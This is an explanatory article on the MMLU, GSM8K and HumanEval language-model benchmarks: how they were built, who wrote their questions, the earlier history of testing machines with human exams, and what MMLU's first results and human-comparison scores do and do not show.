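# MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval: what these language-model tests were built to show and why they are still reported

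## What are MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, and are they really human exams?

MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval are three sets of test questions for language models, computer systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) consists of arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks in Python. They appeared in 2020 and 2021, and developers have since used them to compare models. People wrote GSM8K and HumanEval for machines, so only MMLU roughly fits the common description of all three as human exams that machines have learned to pass.

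MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Because the questions stay the same, people can compare a model from 2021 with one from 2026. Most benchmarks are public, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, so outsiders can repeat a test and check the result. Software usually marks the answers. It can handle large numbers of them and treats different models alike, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A headline measure is a benchmark score that a developer puts in the main table or text of a model announcement. MMLU often serves as one, according to *MMLU*, a reference page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A benchmark reaches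 saturation when the best models score so close together near the top that it can no longer rank them.

### How a model takes each test

An MMLU question offers four options. An invented one in the same style:

> A shop cuts the price of its umbrellas, and its income from umbrellas falls. Over this range of prices, demand for umbrellas is (A) perfectly elastic, (B) elastic, (C) unit elastic, (D) inelastic.

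The answer is D: so few extra customers came that the lower price cost the shop money. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave a model each such question as part of a longer text. The text starts with a line naming the subject, then gives up to five questions with their answers, and ends with the new question and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The testers compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D and take the most likely letter as the model's choice, so the model never has to write a sentence. Random guessing would score 25% on average.

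Few-shot prompting means showing the model a few solved examples before the question it must answer. It helps most with a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Such a model won't necessarily follow a question with an answer, and the examples make a single letter the obvious continuation. They raised the MMLU score of the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, from about 37.7% to 43.9%.

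GSM8K has no options to choose from. Another invented item:

> A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each. She sells 30 rolls in the morning and half of the remaining rolls in the afternoon. How many rolls does she have left?

The answer is 9, and the model has to produce that number itself. It usually does so through a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before its answer: 6 × 8 = 48 rolls, 48 − 30 = 18 after the morning, 18 ÷ 2 = 9. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that a smaller GPT-3 model solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out its working, but only 5.2% when trained to give the answer alone. Marking checks only the final number, so a solution with faulty reasoning counts as correct if the number is right.

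Cobbe and colleagues made GSM8K to test verifiers, which are models trained to judge whether a proposed solution is correct. Their verifier rated a hundred candidate solutions to each problem, and the system used the highest-rated one as its answer.

A HumanEval problem gives the model the opening of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest. For example (again invented):

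```python
def count_long(words, n):
    """Return how many words in the list have more than n characters.
    >>> count_long(["ant", "horse", "cat"], 3)
    1
    """
```

One correct completion is `return sum(len(w) > n for w in words)`. A programmer could also write a loop that goes through the list and keeps a tally, which would be equally correct but look quite different. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) therefore judged programs in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* by functional correctness, meaning whether they pass tests when run. HumanEval problems have an average of 7.7 tests each, and each test runs the function on an input and compares its output with the correct one.

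HumanEval scores are reported as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs sampled from a model passes the tests. If a model's attempts at a problem succeed 30% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 30% and its pass@5 is about 83%, because five attempts in a row fail only about 17% of the time. The benchmark score is the average over all the problems.

The same model can thus have very different HumanEval scores, depending on how many attempts the testers allow. The number of attempts is part of the evaluation protocol, which covers everything about how testers run a test, including the prompt, the examples, and how they read and score the answers. Protocols also vary for MMLU and GSM8K. EvalScope, a current software package for running benchmarks, supplies five solved examples for MMLU by default but also supports prompts that ask for a chain of thought first. Consistent practices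 for this kind of testing "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice that the US standards agency NIST issued with a draft guide in 2026.

### The three side by side

| | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2021 |
| Makers | Hendrycks and colleagues, at UC Berkeley and three other universities | OpenAI, with the data company Surge AI | OpenAI |
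| Test items | 14,079 | 1,319 | 164 |
| Answer format | One letter out of four | A whole number | The body of a Python function |
| Who wrote the items | Mostly writers of practice tests, course questions and book questions; students collected them | Paid contractors | OpenAI engineers and researchers |

The MMLU figure comes from the test's makers, who collected 15,908 questions and set aside five per subject as solved examples and another 1,540 for adjusting a model's settings. The GSM8K figure comes from *Grade School Math 8K*, the dataset's description on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. It lists another 7,473 problems for training models, which is most of the collection. HumanEval has no training problems.

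### Who wrote the questions

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the MMLU questions by hand from free online sources. Many are practice questions for human exams, including the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use for graduate admissions, and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The "Professional Psychology" questions come from practice material for the exam psychologists take to enter the profession. Other questions come from undergraduate courses or were written for readers of Oxford University Press books. MMLU is not entirely a human exam, because some of its questions on moral scenarios come from ETHICS, a dataset for testing the moral judgement of models. It is also much longer than exams for people. Each of its 57 subjects has at least 100 test questions, which Hendrycks and colleagues note is already longer than most such exams.

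Hired workers wrote the homework-style problems in GSM8K, and the "grade school" in its name refers only to the level of the mathematics. OpenAI first hired freelancers through Upwork, who wrote about a thousand problems, and then turned to Surge AI for the rest. Surge AI's account of the work reproduces OpenAI's instructions to the writers. Each problem should take two to eight steps, all easy enough to do in one's head, and have a single whole number as its answer. Writers were not to use the same setting twice. Surge AI looked for people with degrees in mathematics or the sciences, and had an experienced worker review each newcomer's first five problems.

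OpenAI also used GPT-3 to generate starter questions, which the contractors could adopt, alter or ignore. Surge AI reports that most found it easier to start from scratch because the starters often made no sense. In one, the solver had to find John's favourite number knowing only that it was the square root of George's least favourite. Other contractors then solved every problem independently, and OpenAI fixed or dropped those with conflicting answers. When contractors checked a smaller subset in a second round, they still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. Surge AI says the problems were written "to train language models like GPT-3" and to measure their reasoning.

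HumanEval has the most misleading name of the three, because "human" refers to the people who wrote the problems, not to the people taking the test. Chen and colleagues introduce it under the heading "Hand-Written Evaluation Set". According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for OpenAI HumanEval*, engineers and researchers at OpenAI wrote the problems.

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand because the model they wanted to test, Codex, had been trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. GitHub already held solutions to many existing exercises, and more than ten public collections there contained answers to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. A test that reused such exercises would have run into contamination, which is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training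 data. Writing new problems reduced that risk for Codex, though the team did not claim that every problem was novel. It could not protect later models in the same way, because OpenAI then published the problems on GitHub.

### Why it matters where a test comes from

The main American rulebook for professional exam designers is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by associations for education research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME). Its chapter *Validity* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores for a given use. Under this definition, a test can only be called valid for a particular interpretation and use, and anyone who proposes a new use has to supply new evidence. For example, there may be good evidence for using a mathematics test to place pupils in next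 year's course, but none for using it to judge their teachers.

Much of that evidence comes from people sitting the test. An exam board knows who its candidates were, how long they had and how they scored, so it can tell what a mark of 70% means among those candidates. These comparison scores are called norms, and according to the rulebook, as quoted in the course notes *Norms and Standardized Scores*, they should "refer to clearly described populations". *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) treats a human test as a measuring instrument that its designers have calibrated on a particular population.

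Researchers who study benchmarks have borrowed the term construct validity from the testing profession for the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 research articles, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

The three benchmarks come with much less data on human performance than an exam board would have. MMLU has two human scores. People without special training, recruited on the online job site Amazon Mechanical Turk, got 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get about 89.8%, but did not give the test to a group of experts. They used the 95th-percentile marks on the exams the questions came from (around 87% for medical licensing) and made an educated guess where they had no such figure. A claim that a model has reached "expert level"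 on MMLU therefore compares a measured score with a partly guessed one.

For GSM8K, OpenAI reported that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a test drawn from the dataset. The children were volunteers, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include how many there were or how long they had. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. Human performance on GSM8K could therefore be anywhere from 60% to nearly 100%, depending on the pupils. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, see the same weakness across AI testing, where the humans are often whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or crowd workers. For HumanEval, the closest thing to a human comparison is a remark by Chen and colleagues that some of its problems are comparable to simple questions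 in software job interviews.

There is evidence about what a pass in the medical licensing exam means, but it concerns the complete exam, taken under supervision by medical candidates. That evidence does not extend to MMLU's selection of practice questions borrowed from the internet, and a machine's marks may not mean what a person's do in any case.

GSM8K and HumanEval had no such evidence to draw on, but their makers didn't need it to compare models. Romero and colleagues recount that AI testing grew out of machine learning, where researchers wanted to know which of several methods did best at a task. Researchers can rank two models on HumanEval's 164 programming problems without a human score, but to call either model as good as a human programmer, they need one, along with an account of which programmers earned it and under what conditions.

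## Why did researchers begin giving machines tests written for people?

Researchers first gave machines tests written for people in the 1960s, mainly because the tests were a good supply of difficult problems with clear right answers. Researchers later proposed using such tests to measure machine intelligence, but critics objected that exams don't test knowledge that every human candidate already has.

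### Puzzles and school algebra in the 1960s

Intelligence tests often contain geometric analogies: figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of five answers? *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) describes ANALOGY, a program that could solve many of them. In one example, figure A shows a dot above a triangle with a rectangle inside it. In figure B, the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Figure C shows a dot above a different shape with a Z inside it.

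ANALOGY first split each drawing into separate shapes and identified which shapes were inside, above or to the left of others. It also checked whether rotating, flipping or resizing one shape would turn it into another. From this it wrote rules for changing A into B. Those rules contained details that didn't fit figure C, so the program removed details from each rule until the rule also changed C into exactly one of the answers. When several rules worked, it chose the one from which it had removed the least detail. Here that rule was to remove the dot and put the inner shape to the left of the outer one, so the program chose the drawing with the Z on the left.

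Evans had not given ANALOGY a complete test, but he estimated that it could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 questions. The median score for college-bound pupils rose from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth. Unlike a pupil, the program needed someone to describe every line and curve by hand in coordinates first, and Evans did not conclude that it was as clever as a ninth-grader. He chose these puzzles partly because testers considered them a good test of intelligence, but he expected the main short-term benefit to be better techniques for processing line drawings.

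*Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System* (Bobrow, 1964) drew on first-year high-school algebra books. Bobrow's program, STUDENT, turned the sentences of a word problem into equations and solved them together. In an example from a later textbook chapter, *STUDENT*, Tom's number of customers is twice the square of 20% of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45. The program could correctly calculate that he has 162 customers (20% of 45 is 9, 9 squared is 81, and twice that is 162). It could also look up facts missing from a problem, such as that distance is speed multiplied by time, and it prompted the user for help when it could not solve a problem.

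Algebra suited Bobrow because he already knew how to store the content of a problem and how to solve it, so he could concentrate on the English. School problems also let him compare STUDENT's speed with people's. He reworded some of them to fit the limited English that STUDENT accepted. His appendix lists problems that the program solved, so it doesn't show what mark STUDENT would have got in an algebra exam. Bobrow also proposed a testable definition of understanding, in which a computer understands a subset of English if it accepts sentences in that subset and answers questions based on the information in them.

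Neither program started a tradition of test-taking machines. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, suggested writing one program that could take an entire intelligence test, such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, whose parts range from general-knowledge questions to arranging pictures into a story. *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (Bringsjord, 2011) recounts that researchers mostly forgot this idea and took up another of his suggestions, to write a program that mastered one complex task, such as chess. ANALOGY could do only one kind of puzzle. Critics of giving machines IQ tests had pointed out that a programmer would have to prepare a machine specially for every task, whereas a person only needs to hear the instructions.

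### Vocabulary tests

In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) used a test to check a theory of how people learn so many words from so little information. They proposed that much of this knowledge comes indirectly, from the way words occur together in text. Their method, latent semantic analysis (LSA), recorded which words appeared in which passages of a large collection, then compressed the record so that words from similar passages ended up close together.

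Landauer and Dumais tried LSA on 80 synonym questions from TOEFL, the Test of English as a Foreign Language, which many foreign applicants to American universities take. For each question, LSA picked the option closest to the given word. It scored 64.4%, while a large sample of applicants from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%. Landauer and Dumais had heard that this average was adequate for admission to many universities. That standard may be reasonable for applicants, because people with a good English vocabulary can usually also read and write English. But LSA ignored word order, so it could not follow even a simple sentence. Although it was as good as the applicants at choosing synonyms, its score was not evidence that it could read or write English.

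The computer scientist Peter Turney then got 73.75% on the same questions by counting how often words occurred together on web pages. He also worked on the word analogies in the SAT, the American college admission test. These questions ask for a pair of words related in the same way as a given pair ("puppy" is to "dog" as "kitten" is to "cat"). His programs compared the phrases that connect the words in each pair in large amounts of text, and did about as well as the average applicant. Bringsjord was especially impressed by PairClass, a later Turney program that took seven tests without the hand-coding that Evans had needed.

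Comparisons on the TOEFL questions were unreliable because there were only 80 of them, so luck alone could easily move a score by five percentage points. In *New experiments in distributional representations of synonymy*, Freitag, Blume and colleagues (2005) addressed this by keeping the exam's format but replacing its questions with thousands generated from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups synonyms.

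### Whole exams as a goal

In the early 2000s, Project Halo tried to build a program that could do well on the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. It was part of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's plan for a "Digital Aristotle", a computer with a broad command of science. People wrote the chemistry into the system as formal facts and rules. One system built this way "more or less" scored a 3, a pass, on two sections of the exam, according to *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Davis, 2014).

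Japan's National Institute of Informatics tried to pass the University of Tokyo entrance exam with its Todai Robot project, named after the university's nickname. The "robot" was several programs for subjects including mathematics, physics, English and history. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) note in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that people modified or annotated some of the questions for the programs, so the programs' marks were not strictly comparable with a human candidate's. The project reportedly ended in 2016, partly because it was hard to build a machine that could "grasp meaning in a broad spectrum".

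Researchers also began to collect exam questions in bulk. RACE, a dataset from 2017, has about 100,000 questions on 28,000 passages from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. That was enough to be useful for training systems as well as testing them. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, list other exam datasets in history, geography, law and medicine, most covering one subject. They added a Chinese dataset of 638,436 questions from at least 48 fields. When they searched the web for background reading on each question, they had to discard results that looked like copies of the question.

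### The case for exams and the case against

The best-known test of AI had long been the Turing test, which a computer passes if people who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. In *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, Clark and Etzioni (2016) argued that exams would be a better test. At the Allen Institute for AI, they were developing a program called Aristo to take New York State's school science exams, known as the Regents exams. They wrote that exams give a clear mark and are familiar to the public. Exam questions also range from easy to hard, so a weak program can answer some of them and a strong one still has room to improve.

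Clark and Etzioni also thought that exams were hard to pass with tricks. One Regents question asks which surface would be best for a roller-skate race: gravel, sand, blacktop or grass. A program that only checks which words often occur together gets this wrong, because "sand" often occurs with "surface" and "grass" with "race". Answering reliably, they argued, requires knowing that skating works best on something smooth and that blacktop is smooth. They claimed only that a machine that passed would have several of the skills people associate with intelligence, not that it would be intelligent.

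Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) had gone further in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, starting from a definition of intelligence as excelling at all the intelligence tests that psychologists have established and validated. They then added tests of creativity and mechanical ability, and proposed that AI is, or largely ought to be, the building of machines that do well on all of them, which they called psychometric AI. Their robot, PERI, could solve the part of the Wechsler test in which people arrange coloured blocks. The definition avoids the complaint about ANALOGY because no single-purpose program can excel at all the tests. But no machine of the time came close to doing so, and under this definition success in one exam settles very little. Bringsjord and Schimanski expected that a machine able to pass such tests would be capable of much else as a side-effect. LSA's result on TOEFL gives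 some reason to doubt that, at least for a single test.

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought that exams were the wrong measure altogether. Examiners leave out what "any fool knows" because there is no point in asking questions that everyone gets right, but machines may lack this knowledge. People know, for example, that folding a watermelon won't make it fit into a sandwich bag, and that they can't see the moon with their eyes shut. In a practice paper for the SAT physics test, Davis found that only 8 of the 75 questions drew on everyday knowledge of the world, most of them very slightly. He argued that a machine could therefore pass without any knowledge of how ordinary things behave.

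He also found questions that rewarded the wrong skill. In a Regents paper for fourth-graders, students were given the noon temperature on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees, and had to predict the fifth. A simple program can get the expected answer, 54, by continuing the series, but it would take a much better one to recognize that temperatures don't reliably rise by the same amount each week.

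Davis accepted only one serious advantage of exams, that the public understands what a pass means, and he thought even that could backfire. After one team reported that its system had the verbal IQ of a four-year-old, news outlets announced that a computer was as smart as a four-year-old, though the system could not chat or make up a story. *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (Davis, 2015) proposed writing tests specially for machines. One of its questions asks whether any of the dozen horses owned by a farmer who died more than 200 years ago are still alive.

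Clark and Etzioni replied that exams do test common sense, though indirectly. In another Regents question, a student puts one plant near a sunny window and an identical one in a dark room, and the candidate has to say what the experiment is about. Answering requires knowing that sunlight comes in through windows. They also worried that researchers who wrote their own common-sense questions would build in their own ideas of what common sense is.

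### What Aristo's marks showed

When Clark and Etzioni published their argument, Aristo was averaging 75% on fourth-grade science questions, 63% on eighth-grade ones and 41% on twelfth-grade ones. Those scores covered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, and no system came close to passing a full fourth-grade exam. The institute also held a public contest on eighth-grade questions. More than 700 teams entered, and the best score rose from 32.5% to 58.8% in about four months. *A Survey of Question Answering for Math and Science Problem* (2017) concluded that the smartest AI could not pass high school, and suggested that learning from data might not be enough.

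Two years later Aristo scored 91.6% on the eighth-grade questions and over 83% on the twelfth-grade ones. It combined eight methods, some of which searched a collection of texts for the answer or reasoned over stored facts. Most of the improvement came from BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that had learned from large amounts of text by filling in missing words. The team trained these models further, first on RACE and then on school science questions. Aristo then gave them each answer option with the question and some relevant sentences, and chose the option they rated highest.

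Those science questions included ARC, a set of 7,787 questions for grades 3 to 9 that the institute had released in 2018. ARC has an easy part and a "challenge" part, which contains the questions that simple programs based on text search and word association had got wrong. The challenge part was an attempt to keep using exam questions while removing those that such simple methods could answer.

The results support Clark and Etzioni on several points. Aristo did worse on exams for higher grades, so how hard an exam was for children was at least a rough guide to how hard it was for Aristo. It also scored 93.3% on eighth-grade exams from 2017 to 2019, which didn't exist when the project started. When the team trained a model on the answer options alone, it scored only 38%, against 25% for guessing, so Aristo was not just picking up clues in the wording of the answers.

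However, the 91.6% score covers only about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. It excludes questions with diagrams, which make up about 70% of the exam, and questions that require a written answer. Clark and Etzioni had wanted the challenge to include diagrams because interpreting them takes spatial reasoning.

Davis was wrong about how machines would pass these tests. He had written that statistics over surface features could not solve such questions, and that progress would almost certainly require major advances in representing knowledge and in reasoning. The decisive advance was instead a better way of learning from text. Whether this still counts as surface statistics is debatable, since Clark and colleagues found signs that Aristo did something more. It usually changed its answer correctly when they replaced "increase" with "decrease", and it scored 94% on simple questions containing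 "not". Clark and Etzioni had at least allowed for this outcome in 2016, when they wrote that it would be startling if existing methods needed only more data and computing power.

Davis was right about Aristo on his main point, that a machine could do well in exams and still lack what any child knows. Aristo scored 6% on questions that asked how many objects someone was holding after picking some up and putting some down. This was worse than guessing, because it kept choosing "three". The team knew from other experiments that training on such questions would have fixed the problem. But the exam mark did not reveal it, and an examiner would never think to check whether an eighth-grader who scored over 90% in science could count a few objects.

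### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Meanwhile, most researchers on language were using tests made within their field. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), released in 2018, combined nine tasks into one average score. One task is to decide whether a sentence is grammatical, and another is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. GLUE suited the new language models because it rewarded a single model that could adapt to many tasks. Clark and colleagues saw exams as a useful complement to GLUE because people outside the field had written them.

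The models that raised Aristo's scores also did very well on GLUE, and within a year the best of them had passed its human score. In 2019 some of the GLUE researchers released SuperGLUE, with eight tasks, most of them new and harder. One was a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Davis had helped to design so that simple word statistics would not solve it. Its questions require working out who or what a pronoun refers to. In "Anna lent Beth her coat because she was cold", "she" is Beth, but if "cold" becomes "generous", "she" is Anna. By 2020 models were roughly level with people on SuperGLUE too, as Hendrycks and colleagues noted when they introduced MMLU.

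Researchers now needed a harder test that covered far more subjects, since the models had learned from text on almost every subject and GLUE covered hardly any. Human exams already had questions and answers at every level up to professional qualifications, and Hendrycks and colleagues used them to build MMLU.

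## What was MMLU designed to show?

Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU to measure how much a language model had learned from its training text. By 2020 that text included all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, so it covered tax law, virology and the Ottoman Empire as well as everyday matters.

GLUE and SuperGLUE mostly measured linguistic skills. Several newer benchmarks were designed to measure common sense, meaning abilities that almost every child has. Among the exam datasets, ARC covered only school science, and RACE supplied a passage with each question, so it tested reading more than knowledge. Models were already at or near human scores on many of these benchmarks, but Hendrycks and colleagues thought the models were still well below people at understanding language as a whole, which would mean the benchmarks were missing something important.

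MMLU would therefore test things that people have to study. Some researchers wanted to judge models by their writing, an idea that goes back to the Turing test. The MMLU team thought free writing was too hard to mark because the field had no standard way to score it, so they chose multiple-choice questions.

### Subjects and levels

The 57 subjects fall into four groups: the humanities, the social sciences, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), and other subjects, including medicine and business. Of the 25 subjects with a level in their name, one is elementary, 14 are high-school, six are college and four are professional. In one Elementary Mathematics question, 30 players form teams of five, and the model has to pick the right way to work out the number of teams. A Professional Medicine question gives a patient's blood results after a thyroid operation and asks which damaged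 vessel explains them.

The students who gathered MMLU's questions used only free online material. Hendrycks recommends this approach in the Center for AI Safety's 2022 essay *Devising ML Metrics*. He advises anyone about to spend millions on a benchmark to search the internet harder first, and says that if nothing relevant turns up, the idea may not be a good one. This method tilted MMLU towards subjects that Americans take exams in. It has separate subjects for US history and US foreign policy, and its law questions resemble those of the American bar exam.

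Moral Scenarios is the subject least like any human exam. It has 1,000 problems, about 6% of the collection, according to The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), an investigation of where benchmark questions come from. Each problem has two very short first-person stories, and the model has to say whether each describes something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. In one problem, the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in the first story and in the suburbs in the second, and the correct answer is "Not wrong, Wrong".

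The stories in Moral Scenarios come from the ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) describe in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write one story in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not, and steered them away from divisive topics such as mercy killing. Other workers then labelled the stories, and the team threw out those that caused much disagreement. The answers counted as correct are therefore the ones that a group of English-speaking online workers agreed on.

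### Why there was no large training set

Most earlier benchmarks came with thousands of practice questions in the same style as the test, and developers trained a model on these before testing it. The model could then raise its score by picking up quirks in how the questions were written.

MMLU has no such question bank. Apart from the few solved examples and the validation questions, which let developers choose a model's settings, everything in it is for testing. (The three parts add up to 15,904, four fewer than the total that the team gives.)

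Hendrycks and colleagues' second reason was that people don't learn a subject from a question bank either, but by reading books and listening to others talk about it. Law, for example, has a 164-volume legal encyclopedia, but fewer than 5,000 questions from the multistate bar exam are available. Nobody could plausibly learn all of the law from those questions, so a model would have to learn it from general reading, and the test should measure what it had learned.

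The team tried both approaches on RoBERTa, a small model. Training on about 2,000 extra law questions brought its score on Professional Law to 32.8%. Training it on about 1.6 million summaries of legal cases before the questions raised the score to 36.1%. This was a small improvement, and the score was still much closer to guessing than to passing.

### The first results

The team tested four sizes of GPT-3. The largest scored 43.9%, while the other three scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing. Scores on MMLU seemed to start improving only with the largest model, whereas on SuperGLUE and a common-sense benchmark called HellaSwag, even small models had scored well above chance and scores had risen steadily with model size.

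It is less clear how large a model had to be. The MMLU paper lists the three smaller versions at 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) and the largest at 175 billion. But OpenAI had not published the sizes of the versions it offered to outside users. EleutherAI, a research group, compared their scores on other tests with OpenAI's published results and estimated that the three smaller versions had about 0.35, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. If that is right, nobody had tested a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, and the improvement could have begun anywhere between about 7 and 175 billion.

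UnifiedQA had the best score in the paper, 48.9%, with only 11 billion parameters, so size alone did not determine performance. Its developers had trained it on other question-answering datasets. Some of its advantage may have come from training on exam-style questions, which would mean that an MMLU score depends partly on skill at answering such questions.

| Group | Subjects | GPT-3 (largest) | UnifiedQA |
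|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 13 | 40.8% | 45.6% |
| Social sciences | 12 | 50.4% | 56.6% |
| STEM | 19 | 36.7% | 40.2% |
| Other | 13 | 48.8% | 54.6% |
| All | 57 | 43.9% | 48.9% |

Scores varied much more between subjects than these averages show. GPT-3 scored 69% in US Foreign Policy and 26% in College Chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects were STEM subjects that involve mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that it learned facts more readily than procedures. For example, GPT-3 could complete the list of arithmetic operations in order of precedence, but when given (1 + 1) × 2, it answered 3.

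It also seemed to have learned things in a strange order. It scored 47.4% in College Medicine but only 29.9% in Elementary Mathematics. Its College Mathematics score, 35.0%, was also higher than its elementary score, but some subjects have only 100 test questions, so a gap of five points could be due to chance.

The other weak subjects were Professional Law and Moral Scenarios. The team found this especially worrying because future models would need to understand what is legal and what is ethical. The format of Moral Scenarios probably explains part of its result. Each question asks about two stories but takes a single answer, so a model that judges each story correctly 70% of the time will get both right only about 49% of the time. The paper notes that this format badly hurt UnifiedQA's performance. A score near 25% on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can't tell right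 from wrong.

The team also tested whether GPT-3's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the letter it chose, matched its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. GPT-3's average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, and by up to 14 points when it did.

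GPT-3 tended to be more confident in subjects where it scored higher. The correlation was 0.63 without examples and 0.81 with them, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But a user could not rely on its confidence to judge a particular answer. When asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, or 23 pairs. Many of its other confident mistakes were also correct answers to slightly different questions. In a report on the new test, Cai (2020) quoted the AI researcher Julian Togelius's earlier comparison of GPT-3 to a clever student who hasn't done the reading and tries to bluff through an exam.

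### The two human scores

GPT-3 scored 43.9%, already above the 34.5% scored by untrained workers on Mechanical Turk. Only the estimated expert score, 89.8%, left a model much room to improve.

That estimate combines 95th-percentile exam marks, which only the top 5% of candidates beat, with educated guesses. The team must have guessed for Moral Scenarios, for example, because no exam board has set those questions. The 89.8% is therefore the estimated score of an imaginary panel with an excellent candidate for each subject. A real doctor would presumably do well in Professional Medicine and much worse in Professional Accounting, and nobody knows what a typical doctor would score on the whole test.

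Later users of the figure often dropped these qualifications. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's model Gopher, lists 89.8% in a table as "Average human expert performance", although its main text calls the figure an estimate. "Average" may refer to the average over 57 subjects, but it is easy to read as the score of an average expert, and a candidate at the 95th percentile is well above average. According to The Markup, Google's chief executive announced in December 2023 that a version of the company's Gemini model was the first to outperform human experts on MMLU, with a score of 90.0%, which is 0.2 percentage points above the estimate.

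### How much of a score is guessing?

A test-taker who knows nothing will still get about a quarter of the questions right, so a score of 43.9% doesn't mean that GPT-3 knew 43.9% of the answers. A simple way to correct for this is to assume that a test-taker either knows the answer or picks one of the four letters at random. Then:

score = known + (1 − known) / 4

Solving for the share of answers known gives:

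known = (4 × score − 1) / 3

For GPT-3 this comes to about 25%. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer 252 correctly without guessing and guess on the other 748. A quarter of those guesses, 187, would be right, for a total of 439 correct answers.

| Test-taker | Score | Share known |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 34.5% | 13% |
| GPT-3 (largest) | 43.9% | 25% |
| UnifiedQA | 48.9% | 32% |
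| Experts (estimate) | 89.8% | 86% |

Correcting for guessing never changes the order of two test-takers, but it changes how far apart they look. GPT-3's raw score was only modestly higher than that of the Mechanical Turk workers, but its corrected score was about twice theirs. Guessing matters much less at the top of the scale, because there are few questions left to guess at.

The model is too simple in several ways. People and machines often know enough to rule out some of the options. Someone who ruled out exactly one wrong answer on every question and guessed among the other three would be expected to score 33.3%, almost what the Mechanical Turk workers got, without being sure of any answer. GPT-3's 43.9% could likewise come from ruling out two options on about three-quarters of the questions and guessing blindly on the rest. It is impossible to tell from the score alone whether a test-taker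 knows a quarter of the answers or has a vague idea about most of them.

Mistaken beliefs, by contrast, raise the estimate of how much GPT-3 knew. When it wrongly chose 23 chromosomes, it wasn't guessing, and its chance of answering such a question correctly was close to zero. If it had such false beliefs on 10% of the questions, its score of 43.9% would imply that it knew about 29% of the answers, not 25%.

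Models don't guess at random either. On the 12 social-science subjects, the smallest GPT-3 scored 30.9% and the next size up scored 21.6%. With at least 1,200 test questions across those subjects, random guessing would seldom score more than about 2.5 points above or below 25%. A model that can't work out the answer may still pick some letters more often than others, and those letters may happen to be right more or less than a quarter of the time. The formula turns the 21.6% into a negative amount of knowledge, which is impossible. It also assumes that every official answer is correct, and some in MMLU are not.

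### What its makers claimed

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a model would need extensive world knowledge and expert-level problem solving to do well on MMLU. They also expected the test's range of subjects to help expose a model's blind spots, and it immediately revealed GPT-3's weakness in arithmetic.

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" did not claim that a model with a high score could practise law or medicine, or compare MMLU scores with performance on any real professional task. It described legal understanding as including the ability to give answers with explanations and conditions, which multiple-choice questions don't test. It also acknowledged that the test is limited to text, although people learn many important concepts from images, sounds and handling things. As a possible next step, it suggested a "Turk Test", in which models would do the varied online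 jobs that people do on Mechanical Turk.

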